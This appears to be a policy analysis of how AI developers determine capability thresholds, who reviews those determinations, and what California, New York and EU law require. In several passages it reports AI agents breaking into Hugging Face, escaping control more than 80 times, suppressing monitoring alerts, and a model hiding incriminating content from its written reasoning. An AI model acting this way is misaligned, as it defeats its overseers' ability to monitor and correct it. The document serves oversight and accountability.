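Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff sent a report on a model's capabilities to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. These two executives decided whether the evidence showed that the model was below the threshold. Before proceeding, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but neither body had to approve it. Anthropic designed the Trust to elect a majority of the board, so the Trust's power over any one determination is indirect.

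Since February 2026, Anthropic has set out much of its reasoning in Risk Reports. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review process used before staff use a new model internally. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment of misalignment risk. Claude may well catch errors, but it is a poor independent check on whether Claude models are trustworthy.

Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's legislative proposals, argues that this framework does not bind Anthropic at all on internal deployment.

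Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework leaves the decision to internal governance bodies. For a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level, staff write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The responsible body must find the safety case adequate before the model's general release.

### When a developer has to decide again

A determination can go out of date when the model changes or when people find new ways to use it. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment in several situations:

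- the company plans to release a new frontier model;
- it builds an agent that substantially advances the frontier, even for internal use only;
- it changes how people can use an existing model, for example by allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights;
- an update, or a smaller model trained from a larger one, turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

If it isn't clear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

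OpenAI can also assess a checkpoint, a version saved during training, if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release. The company added more decision points after the break-in at Hugging Face. A model must now pass a safety review before employees use it for practical work, and another before its release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

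Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last fully assessed model, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms. Because Anthropic compared each model with the last fully assessed one, two successive doublings were enough to trigger a new assessment.

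OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union, deals with evidence that appears after release. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI commits to updating its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Further training, riskier uses or a serious incident could all do this. Every six months, the company also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code of Practice.

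Better tools made by outsiders are harder to plan for. Someone could publish software that makes an existing model far better at finding security flaws without changing the model itself. OpenAI monitors new elicitation methods and reassesses its tests "as needed". It may also run lighter tests when it believes a model's risks have changed. Apart from the six-monthly check, neither promise sets a deadline for retesting the model.

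### What outside testers can see and publish

OpenAI's framework provides for outside capability tests when the company thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. The testers include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says their work on frontier capabilities and safeguards against biological misuse led to concrete improvements to its systems. Under the framework, the advisory group weighs outside test results as evidence, so a government institute cannot make the determination or block it.

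OpenAI also controls what private testers publish. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) excerpts its contracts, which require testers to get written approval before publication. The outputs of unreleased models and testers' findings from them are confidential. A tester who thought an early version had crossed a threshold therefore could not announce it without permission. OpenAI offers to pay testers, but never makes payment depend on the results.

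Reviewers have worked under quite different terms:

| Reviewer | Subject | Access | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, for Anthropic (October 2026) | Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Internal Risk Report only | Could veto the review or redact any part; did neither |
| METR, for Anthropic (November 2026) | Automated research | Private Risk Report and extensive other data | Could redact non-public information, and did |
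| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months; selected models and training data | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | Can request redaction of non-public information; bars results on internal-only models |

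In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October review "relatively lightweight". They write that they made only minor changes after feedback from Anthropic and did not alter their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and expected different terms in future.

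### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic, which ended in late October, is the fullest outside investigation of a threshold question so far. OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September.

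Apollo will look for signs that training encouraged models to subvert their safeguards, and check whether monitors would notice. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans a separate test of the monitors. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. None of the four was asked to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Their work could show whether a model was hiding its abilities, which would affect a determination, but not whether OpenAI was right about a model's skill in biology or cybersecurity.

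The access also falls short of the September promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI described METR's scope as "less expansive" than METR's own proposal.

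Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction would matter a great deal in reviewing a determination, because an employee's account might be Apollo's only evidence that the leadership had overruled the Safety Advisory Group. Apollo could still report that OpenAI had declined to attest to something, and explain how this limited its conclusions.

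Transluce negotiated some useful protections. It accepts no payment and will publish which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. It can take disputes directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its complete, unredacted findings. The directors will therefore get information that OpenAI's leadership has not filtered, although the public will see less. Transluce will start its pilot in early December and hopes to make a broader assessment in early 2027.

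### What an auditor could examine

State audit laws could make outside checks less dependent on a developer's invitation. Before the governor had signed the Illinois bill, CIO Dive reported that it would introduce third-party audits of model safety. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

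How much of a determination an auditor could examine depends on whether the audit covers compliance or correctness. An auditor checking compliance could ask for the Capabilities Report, check whether staff set the pass marks before testing, and confirm that the right people had signed. For gpt-oss, the auditor would have needed to see the pre-registered thresholds that OpenAI did not share with METR. An auditor could also ask why Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4 when its scores fell between the rule-out and rule-in marks.

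A developer could pass a compliance audit and still be wrong about its model, because an auditor can confirm that someone exercised judgment without showing that the judgment was sound. To check the finding, an auditor would need the model without its safeguards, the test transcripts, and specialists in the relevant area.

### The developer as judge of its own product

The people who make the final decision are also responsible for the company's revenue, which a finding of dangerous capability can reduce. This can influence even honest decision-makers, because the evidence is often ambiguous and they choose how to interpret it.

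OpenAI's best argument for doing the work itself is that few organisations outside the major AI developers have the infrastructure and skill to run the large training experiments needed to test the worst case for gpt-oss. It therefore asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the tests. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in also shows how hard it is for outsiders to keep up. Mother Jones reports that the three investigators had six days on site in total, and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

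An invented example shows how much access matters. Suppose a developer misses a real crossing 20% of the time, and three-quarters of those mistakes come from faulty tests. A reviewer who reads only the developer's report cannot detect the faulty tests, but catches 70% of the other mistakes. The chance of a missed crossing then falls only from 20% to

$$15\% + 0.3 \times 5\% = 16.5\%.$$

If the reviewer can also run tests and catches 70% of all the mistakes, it falls to 6%.

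OpenAI's argument is a good reason for developers to run the most demanding experiments, but not for them to be the only judges of the results. Outsiders could approve the pass marks beforehand, choose some of the tasks, and examine the raw transcripts afterwards. A developer could allow this without revealing its training methods. Even reviewers who refused the company's money would still depend on it for future access, so a legal right of access would protect them better than access by invitation.

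### Proposals for common levels

OpenAI has also proposed that developers share some of their thresholds. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company called in September for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and named CAISI among the institutions that could help. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers to agree on measures of AI progress and on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold. On 30 November, the company proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human capabilities, according to A News. The limits could rise as safeguards improve.

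The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. To set common benchmarks, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to each of the *N* pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2.

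Developers could all measure perplexity on the same unpublished text, and the score would keep changing after models had passed every multiple-choice test. They would have to correct for differences in how models divide text into pieces. A more serious problem is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks, such as breaking into computers, without making it better at predicting text. Perplexity might therefore roughly measure general progress, but it could not replace tests for particular dangers.

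Thresholds set by a government or a standards body would also stop a developer from rewriting a threshold shortly before judging a model against it, as Anthropic did two weeks before it released Mythos 5. They could reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, which OpenAI cited after pausing work on its most capable models in September. But officials would have to update the thresholds as tests became saturated, and a developer that tested its model badly could still report that the model was below the threshold.

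## What the law requires developers to record and disclose

California, New York and the European Union let a developer define its own capability thresholds. Their rules cover what the developer must record about a determination, who receives that record, and how long the developer must keep the evidence.

### California's SB 53

DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (October 2025) predicted that SB 53 would probably be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. The law's most extensive duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

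California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects. These include how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards based on those assessments, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It could therefore rewrite a threshold, approve a model under the new wording, and publish the change afterwards.

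The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
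- evade the control of its developer or user.

Developers' own thresholds do not match this list exactly. The cyberattack clause may not cover an attack that a model helps carry out under a person's close direction. Automated research is not on the list, so a developer would have to connect it to one of the three items, most plausibly loss of control.

A company must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Much of the report covers practical details, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card with this information counts as the report. Because the statute requires only summaries, a developer need not publish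 individual scores, pass marks or the name of the person who decided.

California's SB 53 does not count internal use of a model as deployment. It does require large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. SB 53 exempts these summaries from the state's public-records law, so the public can't request them.

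A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Leaving a test out of a summary is not a redaction, so this retention requirement doesn't apply to it. The disclosure rules also don't expressly require a developer to keep the transcripts or expert reviews behind a finding.

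### Whether a developer must report a crossing

SB 53's disclosure rules do not expressly require a developer to disclose that a model has reached a threshold. The duty to summarise assessment results comes close, because the developer must define thresholds in its framework and assess its models under it. If an assessment produces a finding on whether a model has reached a threshold, a fair summary would include that finding.

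But the summary concerns catastrophic risk, which depends on safeguards as well as capability. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards, so their risks differ. A developer could truthfully report that a model's risk is low without saying whether the model lacks the capability or its safeguards work.

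SB 53 also does not require developers to report publicly on a model until they release it. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical finding for GPT-6 Astra, 27 days before the public report was due. Its summary of internal use could have reached the state much later. If OpenAI had sent the previous summary on 5 August and kept to three-month intervals, the next would have been due on 5 November, two months after the release.

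Some findings never have to appear in a transparency report. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release, so it did not have to publish a report on that model. Anthropic's November determination on automated research was not about a single model, so no model release required Anthropic to report it.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but crossing a capability threshold is not one. The term mainly covers actual harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

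### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original text with one that closely follows California's law. The two laws have essentially the same definition of catastrophic risk, transparency report and five-year rule for redacted information.

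New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles thresholds, while California requires only a description of its approach. A regulator in New York would therefore have stronger grounds to object to a framework that names a threshold without explaining how staff assess it. Developers in New York will send their internal-use summaries to an office within the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

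A large developer must also have a disclosure statement on file with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company's owners and contacts but does not have to describe what the company's models can do.

The office's power to make rules could prove more important, because it may consider further reporting or publication requirements. It could, for example, ask developers to list the thresholds each model has reached. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law omits the third-party audits included in earlier drafts, so the office will have to rely heavily on what developers send.

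The amendment also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports from public-records requests by citing section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. The intention is clear enough, though someone could use the mistake to argue for access to the reports.

The New York and California laws might also face a federal challenge. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the two as possible "prime targets".

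### The European Model Report

The European rules call for much more detail, but most of it goes to a regulator. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers agree to do when they sign it. Developers that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

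A signatory's framework must normally divide each major risk into measurable tiers, based at least partly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer uses these tiers and a safety margin to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and may proceed only if it is. The margin must allow for problems such as weak elicitation and safeguards that attackers get around.

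In the framework, the developer must also forecast when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The EU AI Office, which supervises these models, gets the unredacted framework within five business days after it is confirmed. If Anthropic had to make such a forecast for automated research, the AI Office could compare it with later events. Outsiders can't do this with the forecasts behind the November determination.

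For each model, the developer then writes a Model Report. In it, the developer must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and list the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. The developer must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. These requirements cover much of what system cards omit when a determination depends on judgment.

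The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks. It must also explain how staff ran and scored the tests, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how the model's scores compare with human scores. The developer must describe the resources it gave internal and outside testers, and outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future models may differ.

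With each relevant test, the developer supplies at least five random samples of what the model received and produced. These can expose serious faults but will often miss occasional ones. If the model refused to cooperate in half of its attempts, five samples would include at least one refusal about 97% of the time. If it refused in only a tenth of them, the chance would be

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41,$$

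or 41%. With 50 samples, it would exceed 99%. The AI Office can ask for a sufficiently large number of samples, so the protection depends on whether its staff do so.

The Model Report is due by the time the developer places the model on the EU market. The AI Office may accept it up to 15 business days later if it believes the developer is acting in good faith and immediately receives an interim report. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the wider risks, but the developer can leave most of the test results for the full report.

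OpenAI's commitments to update its reports, including the six-monthly check, follow the Code. Under the Code, a much better test may also be a reason to update a report. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

The public sees far less, because a developer has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and may remove sensitive details. It doesn't have to publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. A developer that relies on such comparisons might therefore publish nothing about some of its models under the Code, though it would have to justify the comparison to the AI Office.

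Some information could instead reach the public through outside evaluators. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to or safer than a reference model. A developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. By contrast, OpenAI's contracts with private testers require its written approval before they publish.

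The Code also sets a longer retention period than the state laws. A developer must keep detailed descriptions of its tests, results and safeguards for at least ten years after release. It must also keep track of its key decisions, but the Code sets no separate retention period for them.

### GPT-6 Astra under the three sets of rules

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, after the California law took effect and a month after the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI has signed the Code. The New York column below shows what New York would require of OpenAI if it released the same model after 1 January 2027. The table assumes that Astra exceeds the state laws' computing threshold, which is very likely.

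| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI must write | Summaries of its risk assessments, their results, outsiders' involvement and other steps under its framework | The same | A Model Report with its reasons, all relevant test results and samples |
| Who receives it | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| When | By 3 September | By the release date | By 3 September, or by 24 September with an interim report, if OpenAI entered the EU market on 3 September |
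| Internal use | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Confidential summaries to the financial regulator's office, normally every three months | Included in the Model Report |
| Must it state that Astra reached the threshold? | Not expressly, though a fair summary of results would | The same | In effect yes, because its framework must identify the highest tier reached |
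| What the public sees | The report, with redactions explained | The same | A summary, if one is necessary |
| What OpenAI must keep | Information it redacted, for five years | The same | Detailed test records, for at least ten years |

OpenAI published more than California requires. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, states that Astra "meets our Critical threshold" and explains in plain language what the model can do. It also discloses that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. The Code gives reasoning that is harder for people to read as an example of a change that developers should report to the AI Office.

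The overview announces the finding under the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI uses a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May, to meet its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026). The highest cybersecurity tier in that document, Tier 3, has almost the same wording as Critical in the Preparedness Framework. Readers have to compare the two documents to see that Astra also reached Tier 3.

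The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, but the framework OpenAI published in May has no Tier 4 for cybersecurity. OpenAI describes this document as a public summary, so the full version sent to the AI Office may contain a higher tier. The company may also have added one since May. If there is no higher tier, OpenAI would have to define one and forecast when it expects its models to reach it.

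Under the Code, a material change in how a model is integrated into other products can require a new Model Report. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by the model. The system card's public change log lists the appendix, but only OpenAI and the AI Office would know whether the company also revised its Model Report.

### How system cards have changed

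Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing detailed system cards before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 included pass marks, scores, and evidence for and against the model having crossed a threshold. The November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 also listed corrections, so neither practice can be attributed to SB 53.

The clearest change is in how Anthropic words its conclusions. In the Opus 4.5 card, as quoted by the personal blog dave-engineer (2025), Anthropic concluded that the model "does not cross either the AI R&D-4 or CBRN-4 capability threshold". From May 2026, Anthropic instead summarised its conclusions about Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 by comparing each model with stronger ones. It added that Sonnet 5's alignment risk was very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

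A reader can check the older sentence against a written threshold, but checking the newer summaries also requires finding out what Anthropic concluded about the stronger model. The newer summaries give a clearer view of overall risk, which the older sentence did not describe.

The law probably did not cause this change. In February 2026, after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. The comparisons began after Anthropic rewrote its policy later that month. They also mostly concern models that Anthropic considers no more capable than an existing one. For Mythos 5, which advanced the frontier, Anthropic applied the CB-2 threshold directly and explained at length why the decision was difficult.

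OpenAI's wording went from a precautionary designation for ChatGPT agent to a definite finding for Astra. The evidence for Astra was much stronger, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the law either. But Astra's case shows that legal duties don't always make developers avoid definite findings.

### A record to check or a reason for caution

California's legislators found that voluntary reporting was not always consistent or sufficient, and concluded that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". On this view, even a brief summary is valuable because it records what a company claimed on a given date. If a model later proves more dangerous than claimed, investigators can compare the claim with the evidence.

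That argument is stronger for the European rules. The AI Office receives test results, samples and the conditions that would undermine the developer's reasoning, and the developer must keep detailed records for ten years. California may later have little more than a summary and whatever the developer chose to keep. A developer can also keep good records of a bad process. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release that model under ASL-3, but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

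The opposing view is that legal duties make developers disclose less. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company's lawyers may prefer cautious statements to informative ones. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, already advises developers to review their risk-management and documentation practices before the New York law takes effect.

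One edit to the Opus 4.6 card could support either view. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic changed a reference from "all future models" that exceed Opus 4.5's capabilities to "all future frontier models". The added word narrows the statement, as a cautious lawyer might want. But Anthropic listed the change publicly, where readers can check it, and explained that the new wording exactly matches the commitment in the Opus 4.5 card.

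Published reviews of compliance could help settle the question, but little has been published so far. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares leading companies' public documents with a draft of the Code. The comparison is a useful baseline, but it predates the duties and doesn't assess compliance with them. METR's reviews examined Anthropic's reasoning about risk rather than its legal compliance.

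The reports that state agencies must publish are unlikely to show whether developers' determinations were correct. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will report each year on safety incidents, in anonymised and combined form. New York's office will start reporting a year later and may include other information relevant to safety. Neither office has to review the determinations themselves.

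Regulators could reduce the problem of guarded wording by requiring a standard entry for each threshold, listing the model version, the outcome, the date, and whether the finding was definite or precautionary. Developers could still explain their doubts, but they would have to state the outcome clearly. New York's office could consider such a requirement under its existing powers.

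## Legal exposure created by a developer's own finding

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. If that framework requires a safeguard for models with High capability, a developer that finds its model has reached that level takes on a legal duty to apply the safeguard. Using or releasing the model without it can then break the law, even if nobody is hurt. A finding that the model is below the threshold creates no such duty, though the developer may later have to defend that finding.

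This duty covers only the framework that a developer publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic's SB 53 framework is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project. Anthropic could therefore break a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy without violating its SB 53 framework, although a public promise can still support a claim that the company misled people.

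### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's first High designation in cybersecurity led to the first public dispute over such a duty. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI tests for three skills that past severe cyberattacks had required: finding advanced exploits, carrying out a whole attack, and working consistently. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. Its predecessor had fallen short on the consistency test, which involves breaking into web applications. It succeeded 87% of the time and GPT-5.3-Codex 90%, a difference of about three successes in 102 attempts. OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High, so it made the designation as a precaution.

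The dispute is about the safeguards against misalignment that a High cyber model needs before large-scale internal use. The system card's introduction says OpenAI is activating the safeguards associated with High. Much later in the card, OpenAI concedes that its internal monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on these risks, because the monitoring reviews the model's activity only afterwards and can't prevent harm.

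OpenAI calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" in a note in the card. It acknowledges that readers could take the wording to require the safeguards for any internal deployment of a High cyber model. The company says it meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore SB 53, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The group argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

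OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion. He also notes that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a release.

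OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, since a model that can't work for long without help has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But this reading depends on the model lacking a capability that OpenAI admitted it could not test robustly. The card also reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This weakens a conclusion based on proxy tests, though it doesn't prove autonomy, because experts were using the model. OpenAI also applied two standards of proof. It treated the model as High because it couldn't rule that out, but treated the model as lacking autonomy because it had seen no evidence of autonomy.

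The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Those were newer models, so the attack doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but it makes the same defence much harder for OpenAI to use for its later High models. Other experts thought the models might already have been Critical, which would have required OpenAI to halt development. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether they were, so there was no finding that anyone could hold the company to.

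### What California has done since

In February, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and it does not appear to have announced any action on the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint since. Attorney General Rob Bonta did open a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September. That month he also said his office was examining OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. At the end of the month he served a subpoena, which the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes as part of a wider inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents.

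On 16 November, the state sued OpenAI on two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, rather than for the penalties that SB 53 provides. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, much as the Midas Project did, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped.

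California is asking a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 incidents counted as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misleading statement separately, as California courts did when they imposed about $302 million in a case over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh.

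OpenAI said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major developer has identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

### False statements and penalties

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

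A determination must meet both conditions. If staff sincerely believe that a model is below a threshold but have ignored an obvious failure of elicitation, their statement may be honest but not reasonable. The exception also covers only statements, not a developer's failure to follow its framework. OpenAI's good faith about an ambiguous clause would therefore not by itself defeat the Midas Project's main charge. OpenAI would have to show that the clause did not require the safeguards.

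| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | Much the same as California | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information |
| Other violations | Not following the framework; not publishing or reporting what the law requires | Much the same as California | Breaching the duties for general-purpose models; refusing access or ignoring the Commission's orders |
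| Maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |

For a large company, the maximum fine is much higher in Europe than in California. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion. A company with that turnover could be fined $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can fine a developer only for intentional or negligent conduct, and it must consider commitments made under the Code of Practice.

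### A finding as evidence in a lawsuit

People who suffer harm can also sue under ordinary civil law. In a negligence case, they have to show that a reasonable company would have foreseen the danger and done more to prevent it. A dated finding that a model can break into well-defended systems is strong evidence that its developer knew of the danger.

California's complaint uses OpenAI's own statements against it. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint also cites two findings that OpenAI published when it could have said less: that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and, in later research, that more capable models are harder to supervise.

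Plaintiffs can also use the same evidence differently, to claim failure to warn. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) brings such claims under both strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability in California, the plaintiff has to show that the risk was known or could have been known from the best science of the time. Under negligence, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable company would have given a warning. A published High finding proves that the developer knew of the risk, but the developer can answer that the system card was itself a warning. That defense may work against a customer who had the card, but it would not help much against a hospital that someone else attacked with the model.

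Strict liability usually applies to products, and courts have not settled whether an AI model is one. Florida's suit over ChatGPT could help settle that. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that two of the suit's ten claims are for product liability and describes them as the most consequential. The suit concerns harm to ChatGPT's users rather than a capability threshold, but it also depends on what the company knew. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings.

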